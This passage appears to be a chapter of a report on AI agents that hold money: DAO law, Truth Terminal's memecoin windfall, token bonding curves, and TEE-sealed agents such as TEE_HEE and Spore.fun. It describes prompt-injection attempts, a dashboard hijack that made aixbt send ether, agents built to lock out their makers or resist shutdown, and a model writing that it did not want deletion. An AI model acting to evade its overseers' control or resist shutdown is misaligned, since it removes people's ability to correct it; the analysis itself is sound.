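Wyoming was the first US state to pass a DAO law, which took effect on 1 July 2021. The law treats a DAO as a kind of LLC and lets its founders have smart contracts manage it. People still have to file the founding documents and maintain a registered agent. The law also dissolves a DAO that stays inactive for too long, which could be a problem for a work like a Plantoid that sits idle between donors. Utah has also passed a DAO Act, according to JD Supra's *DAO or Dare*.

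Wyoming added a second form in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. After the Lido ruling, ForkLog quoted a post by Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, who called the decision a "huge blow" to decentralised governance. Jennings warned that even posting in a forum might make somebody liable, and recommended using the DUNA.

The warning about forum posts goes further than the ruling, since Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures, which had bought tokens but had not clearly taken part in governance. Large investors still have a reason to want a registered form. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* warns more cautiously that token holders who actively take part in governance may be personally liable.

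A DUNA can own property and appear in court in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It must have a nonprofit purpose. It can run a business but cannot pay the profits to members as dividends. This restriction would be a problem for Botto, which shares its auction income with the people who vote, unless it could present those payments as wages for their work.

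A DUNA must also have a minimum number of members. This rules out Bayern's memberless company but not his company of figureheads, because a founder could recruit enough members to satisfy the rule and then give them nothing important to decide.

The Marshall Islands, a country in the Pacific, lets a DAO register as an LLC under a 2022 act. The company still needs a registered agent there, and somebody has to apply on its behalf. As in Wyoming, the attraction for most DAOs is that members get limited liability while keeping their votes on a blockchain.

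None of these forms protects people from liability for their own conduct. Before bZx became a DAO, an ordinary LLC owned it, and the CFTC still brought a case against the company and both of its founders, who settled in September 2022.

### Managed by software, or backed by nobody

American law already allows software to manage a company. Carol can form an LLC, agree that the agent's decisions bind it, and remain its member. Under Wyoming's 2021 law, she can state in the public filing that the agent manages the company. Carol owns the company, which owns the agent and its earnings.

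It is much less certain that the law allows a company with no human owner. Step 4 depends on a reading of the statutes that a court could reject. Circular ownership and powerless members are legally safer, but they work only if friends keep their promises or strangers never take an interest. The DAO statutes do not help, because they are meant to protect members rather than remove them.

If a court did accept a memberless company, the company would still have to pay a registered agent to receive its post and a lawyer to defend it. Suppose the registered agent and state fees cost $600 a year and the lawyer's retainer costs $2,400 (both figures are invented). That would add $8.22 a day to the $10.60 that the drawing agent already spends. If the drawing agent earned $12 a day, it could pay for its model and server, but not for the company that owned them.

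## 2024–2025: Truth Terminal and the market in AI agent tokens

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, was the first AI agent to get rich, at least on paper, and it did so before anybody had set up a company to hold its money. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand, created it. In October 2024 strangers sent it tokens that were soon worth more than $1 million at market prices. Over the next few months, people launched thousands more tokens in honour of Truth Terminal or other AI agents.

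### How Ayrey made it

In early 2024 Ayrey set up two copies of Claude Opus, Anthropic's AI model, to talk to each other indefinitely. He steered one towards subjects such as consciousness and had the other simulate a computer. He published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to *Slop World*, an article in Mike Solana's newsletter Pirate Wires, there were about 9,000 conversations, roughly a third of which drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. In one, the copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image that people posted on early internet forums to shock each other.

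Ayrey then tried to make a copy of himself that could keep Claude company. He took Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on his own chats with Claude. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that the chats came to perhaps 500 megabytes.

Because of a mistake in Ayrey's code, most of the training data came from moments when Claude had refused his requests. The model therefore learned to write like Ayrey at his most provocative. He compared it to his teenage self, who grew up on forums full of insults and crude jokes. It wrote most often about the goatse religion and the spread of memes. It also wrote that it did not want to be deleted, which is unsurprising in a model trained on conversations about machine consciousness.

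Ayrey gave the model an X account in 2024. *Slop World* dates this to July and The Information to the spring.

### The grant from Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, an early follower of the account, co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the investors sued in the Lido case. Truth Terminal had posted requests for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions, and the account accepted on the understanding that it would go on writing jokes and poetry.

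The payment nearly failed because the model made up a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked for one, according to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article on an Argentine news site. Nobody would have had the key to that address, so the money would have been lost. Ayrey noticed, created a real wallet and corrected the post. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) dates the payment to 9 July 2024. MDZ reports that the first expense was $1,000 to Ayrey for access to an image-generation service.

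The grant is the clearest case of real money in Truth Terminal's history. It would have paid to run the drawing agent from the first section for almost 13 years, at $10.60 a day. A model of Truth Terminal's size that mostly writes short posts is also cheap to run, but lawyers and staff are expensive.

### GOAT

Over the summer Truth Terminal posted repeatedly about a "new species of goatse" called Goatseus Maximus. In the second week of October somebody created a token with that name and the ticker GOAT on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token within minutes on Solana, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum. GOAT is a memecoin, a token based on a joke, and gives its holders no votes and no claim on income.

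Nobody has publicly identified the coin's creator. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, notes that Ayrey had hinted in August that he might do something similar. Some crypto traders wrongly believed that the AI had launched the coin itself; Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit an anonymous developer. According to Arkham (2024), Andreessen denied having any stake in GOAT.

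An X user asked Truth Terminal for a Solana address so that people could send it some of the new coins. Ayrey created a second wallet, and the account posted the wallet's address. GOAT holders sent tokens, and Truth Terminal repeatedly praised GOAT on X. The Daily Dot reported that the price jumped when it posted this praise.

The table shows the paper value of the first 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet. There are about a billion GOAT, so at $0.52 each, all of them together would be worth about $520 million.

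| Date | GOAT | Truth Terminal's 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2024 | Over $150 million in total | About $0.3 million |
| 16 October 2024 | Over $250 million in total | About $0.5 million |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 each | $1.0 million |
| Highest price by 25 October 2024 | $0.85 each | $1.6 million |
| Peak, November 2024 | About $1.3 billion in total | About $2.5 million |
| Late January 2025 | $0.32 each | $0.6 million |

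The first prices come from Protos and the Daily Dot, the next two from Lazar, and the peak from *Slop World*. The last price is from CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025). Truth Terminal owned more GOAT by then, about 0.5% of the total.

### Why paper value is not money

The usual measure of a token's worth is market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. It is a poor guide to how much money the holders could get by selling.

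Most small tokens trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds some of the token and some ordinary currency. If the pool holds N tokens and D dollars' worth of currency, the price is D/N, and the contract keeps the product D × N constant as people trade. Somebody who sells q tokens to the pool therefore receives

$$\text{payout} = D - \frac{D \times N}{N+q} = D \times \frac{q}{N+q}$$

In an invented example, a memecoin has a billion tokens priced at 1 cent each, and its pool holds 20 million tokens and $200,000. Its creator sends Truth Terminal 50 million tokens, worth $500,000 on paper. If Ayrey sold them all at once, he would receive $200,000 × 50/70, or about $143,000, and the price would fall by 92%. The coin's market capitalisation was $10 million before the sale, but unless new buyers arrived, its holders together could not take out more than the $200,000 in the pool.

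By January 2025 the wallet contained more than 500 different memecoins. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, put their value at $43 million, of which more than $25 million was in one token, BORI. MDZ gives a peak of $66 million. People had sent most of the tokens in the hope that Truth Terminal would mention them. Vasileva notes that selling these donations quickly would more or less kill the projects behind them, and no buyer had offered close to $43 million for all the tokens.

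The largest sale that Ayrey announced was of Fartcoin, a memecoin inspired by one of Truth Terminal's posts. The coin's market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. On 21 January Ayrey and a finance committee sold a large block privately to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to dump the coins on the market. Vasileva reports that 15 million Fartcoins left the wallet. At the market price two days later, $1.45, they would have been worth about $22 million, but she does not report what the buyer paid, and sellers in private deals usually accept a discount.

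CoinGape reported that Fartcoin's price fell by over 16% in a day anyway, while GOAT rose by 16%, since much of the proceeds of the sale had gone into buying more GOAT. Truth Terminal kept about 5.1 million Fartcoins, worth $7.4 million on paper, some of which Ayrey could sell to pay expenses. It is unclear how much spendable money the holdings have brought in, but it is certainly far less than the headline figures.

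### Who approved the posts and held the keys

Accounts of Ayrey's part in the writing differ. Lazar, who had followed the account since its launch, wrote that the model could post what it liked, while Ayrey filtered out racism and decided which posts it should reply to. Ayrey described a larger role to Agnew, saying that the model produces several possible continuations of a text and he follows the ones he finds most novel. He also told Pirate Wires that he did not let it post some things. He was at least its editor, and his choices had a good deal of influence over what the model seemed to think.

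According to The Information, the bot began promoting GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. That may well be true, since the model already wrote about little else. But Ayrey could have stopped the posts. He had a financial reason to let them continue, because he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth more than $800,000 in late October, though Lazar thought he was mainly enjoying the absurdity of it.

According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey wrote on X that Truth Terminal's wallet was "managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a legal entity. MDZ reports that he gave the AI system some access to the bitcoin wallet but none to the Solana wallet that held the memecoins. Lazar goes further and says the bot could act only through Ayrey. Many people tried to get its money through prompt injection, which means writing messages that trick a model into following a stranger's instructions. Even if the model had agreed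 to send the money, Ayrey would still have had to make the payment.

People could still rob Ayrey or impersonate him. He said a hacker took over his own X account on 28 October 2024. According to Protos' *Crypto's most popular AI 'bot' Truth Terminal can't launch its own website*, the hacker used it to promote a scam token that drew $400,000 in purchases. The article also reports that Truth Terminal had supposedly set up a website for GOAT, but the registration relied on Ayrey's login codes and a person had to fix a fault with the web address. Before the fault was fixed, somebody hijacked the site to steal from visitors.

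Ayrey told Agnew that Truth Terminal had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf, and Lazar called him "the agent's agent". Truth Terminal could influence Ayrey, but he could refuse. He was in control throughout 2024, judged by who could spend the money or switch the system off.

### Tax and the Truth Collective

Ayrey was also effectively the bot's owner. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review found him legally responsible for its wallet, intellectual property and management. Strangers could therefore increase his legal burdens by sending the bot tokens he had never asked for.

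Tax was one of those burdens. Some tax authorities count tokens as income at their market price on the day a person gains control of them. A person who received tokens worth $1 million and owed 40% in tax would have a $400,000 bill, even if the tokens fell to $100,000 before the person could sell them. According to Vasileva, lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a large tax bill based on paper values. In October, Lazar had doubted that tax officials would be impressed if Ayrey simply declared the wallet to be the bot's.

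In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. MDZ identifies it as a non-profit called the Truth Collective. The foundation can hire a team and buy computing hardware, and it lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Ayrey also assembled a council of what he called highly ethical people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. Their conversations with the bot are to be used as training data.

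CoinGape reports that Ayrey called the arrangement short-term and similar to guardianship or conservatorship. In a conservatorship, a court appoints someone to manage the property of a person who cannot manage it alone, but that person still owns the property. Truth Terminal has no legal personality, so the foundation legally owns the property, including the bot itself. By 2025, the dispute over whether the law should ever recognise a program as an owner extended well beyond Truth Terminal.

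The council would have difficulty following the bot's wishes. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money. A conservator who let a ward do that would probably face legal action. The foundation can refuse on the bot's behalf, but then the council is deciding what the bot should want.

The foundation can spend Truth Terminal's money and has the same legal capacity as any other non-profit. MDZ writes that Truth Terminal earned $66 million and "can't spend a cent" because no legal system has a way to deal with it, but that is true only of the software.

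### Tokens for every agent

Truth Terminal's admirers launched the GOAT token without asking. By the end of 2024, platforms offered to create an agent and its token together, so that an agent's makers could raise money from speculators on the first day.

The largest platform was Virtuals, which runs mainly on Base, a cheaper network connected to Ethereum. A user writes a description of the agent's personality and purpose, pays a fee in VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, and receives a new token for the agent. Others buy the agent's token with VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's token adds to demand for VIRTUAL. Owning an agent's token doesn't normally make someone the agent's legal owner.

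The project ai16z, by contrast, started with a fund. The developer Shaw Walters launched it in October 2024. Its name plays on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's firm. An AI agent modelled on Andreessen was to invest the money, and buyers of the token AI16Z would have a stake in the fund. *Marc AIndreeson*, a page of the project's documentation, lists autonomous trading as part of the plan. The plan also included a "marketplace of trust", which scored people who recommended investments so that the agent could rely more on those with better records.

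Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported soon after the launch that people controlled everything the fund did. It called the marketing "AI-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. The project's most useful product was Eliza, its free software for building agents that can post on social media and use wallets. The project renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025, which also ended the confusion with the venture capital firm. Eliza does not need a token, but many people who built agents with it launched one, and ElizaOS opened its own token-launching platform in April 2025.

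### How a bonding curve sets the price

A new token has no buyers or sellers yet, so a platform needs some other way to price it. Pump.fun, Virtuals and similar platforms use a bonding curve, a formula in a smart contract that raises the price with each token sold. The curve usually works like the pool described above, except that it starts with imaginary money.

Suppose a platform creates a billion tokens for an agent, puts 750 million on the curve and holds back the other 250 million. The contract sets the opening price as though it held $9,000 and 1,125 million tokens, and the product of these two amounts stays constant as people buy. These numbers are invented, but Pump.fun's curve has the same form.

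| Tokens sold | Total paid by buyers | Price per million tokens | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $8 | $8,000 |
| 250 million | $2,571 | $13 | $13,000 |
| 500 million | $7,200 | $26 | $26,000 |
| 750 million | $18,000 | $72 | $72,000 |

When the curve sells out, the token "graduates". The contract moves the $18,000 and the 250 million spare tokens into an ordinary pool on an exchange, where trading continues at the same $72 per million. Most tokens never graduate. Before graduation, holders can sell their tokens back to the curve at the current price.

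The first buyer paid $2,571 for 250 million tokens that are now worth $18,000 on paper, equal to all the money in the pool. If the first buyer sells at once, they receive $9,000. The others, who paid $15,429 for their 500 million tokens, can then get back only $4,500 between them, and the last $4,500 stays in the pool. The first buyer has gained $6,429 and the others have lost $10,929. Unless new buyers arrive, the result is the same whether the agent is excellent or stopped working on the first day.

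The first buyers, often the token's creator or someone running a fast trading bot, have a large advantage. A creator who buys the first quarter of the supply can profit even if the agent earns nothing.

### How trading fees reach the agent

Platforms also charge a fee on each trade, commonly around 1%, which a smart contract automatically deducts and divides. On Virtuals, shares have gone to the platform, the agent's creator and the agent's running costs, and the division has changed over time. An agent with its own wallet can receive its share directly, but whoever controls the wallet decides how to spend the money. Truth Terminal's coins, by contrast, were gifts. It had not created GOAT, and in 2024 Pump.fun did not share its trading fees with creators.

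The income from fees is

$$R = f \times s \times V$$

where f is the fee rate, s is the share that goes to the agent or its makers and V is the value of the trading in a day. The table uses a 1% fee and assumes that half of it goes to the agent's side.

| Trading in a day | Whole fee | Agent's half |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $250 |
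| $2,120 | $21.20 | $10.60 |

The last row shows that the drawing agent would cover its daily cost of $10.60 with $2,120 of daily trading in its token. Fee income can therefore keep a cheap program running long after the excitement has passed, and people who say that tokens make agents self-sustaining are right to that extent. Fees are much less suitable for paying people. If the makers hire a team costing $5,000 a day when trading is at $10 million a day, and trading then drops to $50,000, their half of the fee covers 5% of the team's cost.

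All of this money comes from the traders. If the token's market capitalisation is $20 million and $10 million changes hands each day, traders pay $100,000 a day in fees, or $3 million over a month, which is 15% of the market capitalisation. Unlike a customer who buys a drawing from the agent, a trader who pays the fee gets only a chance to sell the token to somebody else at a higher price.

An agent's behavior is only loosely connected to trading in its token. A witty or controversial post can increase trading by drawing attention, but trading also surges when the price collapses and holders rush to sell, so an agent can earn the most on a day when its supporters are abandoning it.

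### The rise and fall

Prices of agent tokens peaked around the turn of the year and fell hard over the following months.

| Token | What it was | Peak | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Memecoin promoted by Truth Terminal | About $1.30, November 2024 | $0.32, late January 2025 |
| AI16Z | Token of the ai16z fund, later ElizaOS | About $2.50, early January 2025 | Under $0.20, April 2025 |
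| VIRTUAL | Token used to buy agents' tokens on Virtuals | About $5, early January 2025 | Under $0.50, April 2025 |

GOAT lost about three-quarters of its value in ten weeks, and the other two lost more than 90% in about three months. Part of the decline came from a general fall in cryptocurrency prices in early 2025. VIRTUAL recovered to around $2 by June, but a business that depended on revenue from trading in its own token would have had to get through the spring before that recovery.

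The fall also reduced the makers' savings, because many teams kept them in their own tokens, like the DAOs that hold large amounts of their own voting tokens. When the price drops by 90%, fee income and savings shrink at the same time.

### The theft from aixbt

Aixbt was one of the best-known agents on Virtuals. It posted commentary about cryptocurrency markets on X. People who held enough of its token could use a private version for research, which gave the token some practical use that GOAT lacked. The agent could also send money from its wallet.

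In March 2025 somebody broke into the agent's maintenance dashboard and queued instructions for it to send ether to an outside address. The agent carried them out, and the thief took about $100,000. Because the instructions came through the maintainers' own channel, the thief did not need the wallet's private key or a message that would fool the language model. The token's price, already far below its January peak, fell again.

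The same attack on Truth Terminal would have had to get past Ayrey, who made the payments by hand. Aixbt could spend more freely, and the thief exploited that. Around this time some developers were already trying to store agents' keys where not even the makers could read them. That alone would not have stopped this theft, because the agent signed the payment itself. It would have had to refuse instructions from its own maintainers, who then could not have corrected its mistakes.

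### Did the agents earn it?

The blockchain analytics company Arkham wrote that GOAT's success supported the idea of cryptocurrency as a banking system for AI. It expected that agents might one day hire freelancers and pay for their own servers. Truth Terminal's money could arguably be called income. Companies pay celebrities to mention their products, and the people who sent Truth Terminal their memecoins were trying to buy the same kind of publicity. The account had about 250,000 followers by 2025, and its posts moved prices. The jokes that attracted those followers were mostly the model's, although Ayrey chose among them.

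An episode from October 2024 suggests that buyers of GOAT were paying for the belief that an AI wrote Truth Terminal's posts. Somebody noticed a spelling mistake in one post and concluded that a person must be writing them. Lazar reports that the price of GOAT plummeted. The jokes were as funny as before and GOAT holders still had no rights, but people now doubted that an AI was behind the posts. Traders had valued that belief mainly because they expected other traders to share it.

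Botto's buyers get a picture, but nobody paid to read Truth Terminal. Andreessen's $50,000 was patronage of the kind artists have long relied on. The donated coins were payment for advertising, though most of the advertisers got no mention and many of the coins were tokens that nobody wanted to buy. The coins gained value because later buyers paid higher prices. On this reading, the agent earned a modest amount and gamblers supplied the rest, which also seems the better description of the wider market in agent tokens. Agents such as aixbt did offer a service, but their tokens rose and fell with the others.

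Truth Terminal's original advertising business did not last long. People kept pestering it to promote their coins, and it once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw the AI into a bath with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced its conversations about cryptocurrency, which also removed people's main reason for sending it money.

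## 2024–2026: agents whose creators cannot read the wallet keys

Andy Ayrey held the key to the wallet containing Truth Terminal's memecoins, so everyone who sent coins was trusting him. An agent whose maker holds its key is the maker's tool, however independent its posts look. The maker can promise to leave the money alone, but cannot deliberately forget the key, and outsiders cannot check that the promise is kept. *Setting your pet rock free*, a post on the website of the AI company Nous Research, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. From late 2024, developers tried to solve it by having the agent create its key where even they could not see it.

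### How a program can keep a secret from its maker

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Most phones have one, which can protect the face data used to unlock the phone. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory, and the hosting company's software can read the operating system's memory. A dishonest host could have robbed StorJ that way. A TEE blocks both kinds of access. Bitcoin Wiki contributors had proposed similar hardware for agents, but it became practical for AI models only when chipmakers added TEEs to the graphics processors that run them. NVIDIA made the feature generally available on its H100 chip in June 2024.

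Suppose Carol wants to convince Bob that she cannot take the drawing agent's money. She could proceed like this:

1. Carol publishes the agent's code and starts it in a TEE on a rented server.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one character.
3. The program generates a private key at random inside the sealed area. It publishes the wallet's address but never sends out the key.
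4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the address. Anyone can trace the signature to the processor's maker, such as Intel.
5. Bob builds the program from the published code and computes the hash himself. If it matches the signed one, he knows that this program, in a genuine TEE, produced this address.

Engineers call this check remote attestation. It confirms which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the published code sends the whole balance to Carol whenever she posts a certain word, the hashes will still match, so Bob has to read the code or rely on somebody who has.

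Cryptography can hide a computation without a special chip, and in 2013 Buterin suggested one such method for splitting a company's key among many computers. That works for a key, but a language model needs far more computing. Allen and colleagues cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each word, or part of a word, with a fairly small model, so an 80-word post would take more than six hours. Running a small model on an NVIDIA chip with a TEE adds less than 7% to the work, and close to nothing for larger models. At 7%, the drawing agent's $6 daily model bill would rise by 42 cents.

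### A week alone on X

Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research company Flashbots, tried the method in public with TEE_HEE, a chatbot on X with its own Ethereum wallet. The open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms (2024) dates the project's code repository to 29 October 2024.

The wallet was the easy part, because the program only had to create a key and keep it. The X account was harder, since an account on a platform has many ways in. Its owner can reset the password by email or phone, post through a connected app, or use a device that is still logged in. The program had to close all of these:

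1. The team gave it the login for an email account with no recovery options. The program checked this and changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to X through a browser running inside the TEE, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other device.
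4. It obtained X's permission to read and post through the interface that X provides for software, and posted every 30 minutes.

The processor produced its attestation just after the password change and included the account's name in it, so a valid attestation with that name could exist only once the program had taken over the account.

The arrangement lasted seven days, or about 336 posts. The program then printed the account's login details to a log, so that the team could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The program also ran on a single machine, which people could switch off at any time. The project's documentation lists an irreversible transfer of control as a requirement for true autonomy, so TEE_HEE did not meet its makers' definition, though the time limit was a sensible precaution for a first attempt.

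The attestation did not cover the language model, which ran elsewhere. The program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. Nous Research acknowledged that it was relying on OpenRouter to run the requested model faithfully. An outsider could check that nobody on the team was typing the posts, but not which model had written them. People had written the program that decided what to ask the model.

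TEE_HEE had no token and, as far as the post describes, no income. Somebody else paid for the server.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun added the missing condition, that an agent must earn the money for its own upkeep. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out computing in TEEs for cryptocurrency, launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun using 17,214 posts by the first agent, records on the Solana blockchain, and interviews with two of the developers.

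Each agent was a program built with Eliza, the free software from the ai16z project, and ran in one of Phala's TEEs. Its life went as follows:

1. It launched its own token on Pump.fun and posted on X to attract buyers.
2. It paid Phala for computing out of the money its token brought in.
3. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring. The code created a new wallet and a new token for each child and copied the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often the child posted.
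4. If the agent missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, it shut down and its remaining money went to a shared fund. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) instead describes the money as going to the parent.

The $500,000 target was easier to reach than it sounds, because a token's total value on paper can far exceed the money that buyers have put in. The invented agent token in the account of bonding curves has a supply of one billion and an exchange pool that starts with $18,000. By the same formula, its total value reaches $500,000 once buyers have put in about $47,000, provided nobody has sold, so one rich buyer could meet the target alone.

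The first agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. The last column of the table shows the number of children divided by the number of agents that could have had them.

| Generation | Agents | Children | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This family of agents stopped growing after the third generation. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

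Hu and Rong attribute the decline to outside pressures and do not give a cause for each agent. Speculators had rushed to buy the tokens of the first two children, Adam and Eve, but lost interest in memecoins soon afterwards. Snipers, traders who buy a new token the moment it appears, often using bots, also did damage. Because an agent's wallet is public, they could watch a parent preparing to launch a child and buy the cheapest tokens in the same block of the ledger as the launch. That left ordinary buyers with worse prices and the child with little money.

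### How much people did

Spore.fun's rules allowed only AI to create AI, and nobody chose which agents would reproduce. But the developers rewrote the launch code twice within a few months to protect the agents from snipers, even though Phala advertises the project as evolution without human intervention. Their first fix spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, which annoyed ordinary buyers who had backed the others. The next version monitored sales in each trial launch, cancelled those that looked suspicious, and announced the token's address only when the buying seemed natural.

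Token holders voted on some of the children's features. Strangers also changed what the agents wrote, because each agent stored the replies it received on X and used them later. Trolls repeated an insult until an agent began to use it. Others posted about someone else's token until the agent wrote as if it owned that token. A TEE protects an agent's memory from the hosting company but not from people whose messages the agent is meant to remember.

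Adam and Eve began with identical code, but two weeks later, when a developer proposed adding community-chosen features to their offspring, Adam's posts rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different stored conversations and the randomness of language models, and they caution against treating it as evidence of real preferences. Tong turned the difference into two sets of rules, one for each agent's descendants, so a person again decided how the lines would continue.

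Accounts disagree on whether anyone could stop an agent. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that even the person who launches a Spore.fun agent cannot shut it down alone. Hu and Rong's earlier paper says that the developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch, and this account is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses Spore.fun as its example of agents that people cannot stop by cutting off their funding. However, 13 of the 14 agents had stopped by May 2025, and the rules stopped agents whose tokens did badly. No single sponsor could cut off the agents' funding, but traders together did so without meaning to.

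### What the builders wanted

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who build such agents why they do it. They interviewed 13 people for 60 to 90 minutes each and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, most from a 2025 conference on AI agents and Ethereum.

The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that traders trust these agents because the keys are "held by agents, not humans", so nobody will dump the tokens. Another asked how depositors could otherwise know that an agent's maker had left no back door. Others liked the idea of an agent that carries out a DAO's decisions at any hour, without waiting for someone to sign.

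The argument about dumping is only partly right. If the drawing agent's key is in a TEE, Carol cannot sell the tokens in the agent's wallet, but she can still sell any that she bought for herself at the bottom of the bonding curve, and those may be the larger share.

The interviewees did not agree on what made an agent decentralised. One pointed out that the models were not on a blockchain and the agents worked through ordinary platforms such as X, so the agents as a whole were not decentralised. Three thought people could stop most existing agents by cutting off the outside services the agents used. One of the Spore.fun developers said they had added a kill switch that stopped the server from running an agent if its token lost value for two weeks.

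Five of the 13 interviewees worked for companies that provide decentralised computing, which such agents would buy. The interviewees also referred the researchers to one another, so their views may be more alike than those of the field. Nobody was interviewed as an ordinary buyer of agent tokens. The study is good evidence of what builders believe, but not of how the agents behave. Hu and colleagues also describe Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet and ai16z as a fund run entirely by an agent, though people controlled the money in both cases.

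### Who still has power over a sealed agent

Even if Carol has done everything right and the drawing agent's key exists only inside a TEE, several other people and companies still have power over the agent.

| Who | What they can do | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Switch off the machine or attack it physically | Running copies with other hosts |
| Model provider | Refuse requests or change the answers | Running an openly available model in a TEE |
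| Processor maker | Vouch for a fake TEE | Splitting the key between chips from different makers |
| Account platform | Suspend the account or limit its posts | Little, while customers are on the platform |
| Whoever approves updates | Install code that gives away the money | Several approvers and a waiting period |

The power of model providers is the easiest to reduce. By August 2026 several companies were selling access to models that run inside TEEs, according to Allen and colleagues. The power of platforms is harder to reduce. X limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and forbids behaviour it considers inauthentic. It also requires accounts that use its developer interface to keep a verified phone number, but TEE_HEE's program had deleted any phone number to keep people out.

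Whoever hosts an agent may be able to extract its key, even from "sealed" hardware. Server makers designed current TEEs to resist hostile software, and gave up some protection against physical attack so that the chips could handle more memory. In these chips, the same data always produces the same encrypted text. The TEE.Fail attack exploits this with a device attached to the connection between the processor and its memory. Allen and colleagues conclude that customers must also trust the hosting company to guard the building. This undermines the popular plan of making agents hard to shut down by running them on many strangers' machines. No single company could then turn the agent off, but any of the strangers might open their machine and look for the key.

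A processor maker such as Intel, or a spy agency working with it, could issue a valid attestation for a TEE that is not sealed. That might not expose the key of an agent that is already running. But an agent that copies itself, like the Level 3 agent that Qu and colleagues describe, must send its key to each new machine, and would send it to the unsealed one too. An accidental flaw in Intel's processors, known as the ÆPIC Leak, also let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software.

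Whoever can approve updates has nearly as much control as someone holding the key, because they can install a version of the program that pays out the balance. The Spore.fun developer told Hu and colleagues that Phala's system could give this power to one person, to several key-holders together, or to a DAO. With a DAO, the agent would have the same weakness that ruined Build Finance, since somebody could buy enough votes to approve such an update. Attestation would reveal the change, because the new program has a different hash, but that helps only if there is a delay before the update takes effect.

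### No thief and no mechanic

Carol could avoid the problem of updates by giving up the power to make them. Nobody could then change the code to take the money or to repair the agent. Spore.fun needed two rewrites of its launch code in its first few months, and X can change its rules or its interface at any time. Language models also make mistakes and can be tricked, and nobody could step in if a sealed agent made a payment like aixbt's.

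Hu and colleagues see a dilemma. An agent without a kill switch may do harm that nobody can stop, but a kill switch puts people back in control and defeats the purpose of sealing the agent. The dilemma seems overstated, because stopping an agent and spending its money are separate powers. One interviewee suggested that a group of key-holders could freeze an agent, which would let them halt a bad payment without being able to make one. A program can also fix in advance where the money goes when it stops, as Spore.fun's did.

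A dishonest host could still exploit the power to stop an agent. If the only copy of the key is inside the machine, shutting the machine down for good destroys access to the money, so the host could demand a ransom. A backup in a second TEE would remove this threat, but it would also make the agent harder to stop for legitimate reasons. One interviewee warned that it is very hard to prove an agent has shut down permanently. Attestation can confirm that a program is running on a particular machine, but it cannot rule out a copy running somewhere else.

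Whether the bargain is worth it depends on whose money the agent holds. If hundreds of strangers have deposited savings with it, they benefit a good deal from knowing that Carol cannot steal them, and they can read the code before they deposit. If the agent holds only its own earnings, the sealed key mainly protects people who are betting on its token. An agent that nobody can correct may also harm people who never dealt with it, which is why commentary such as Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* raises concerns about agents that nobody can shut down.

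## 2025–2026: payment systems for AI agents and how much they are used

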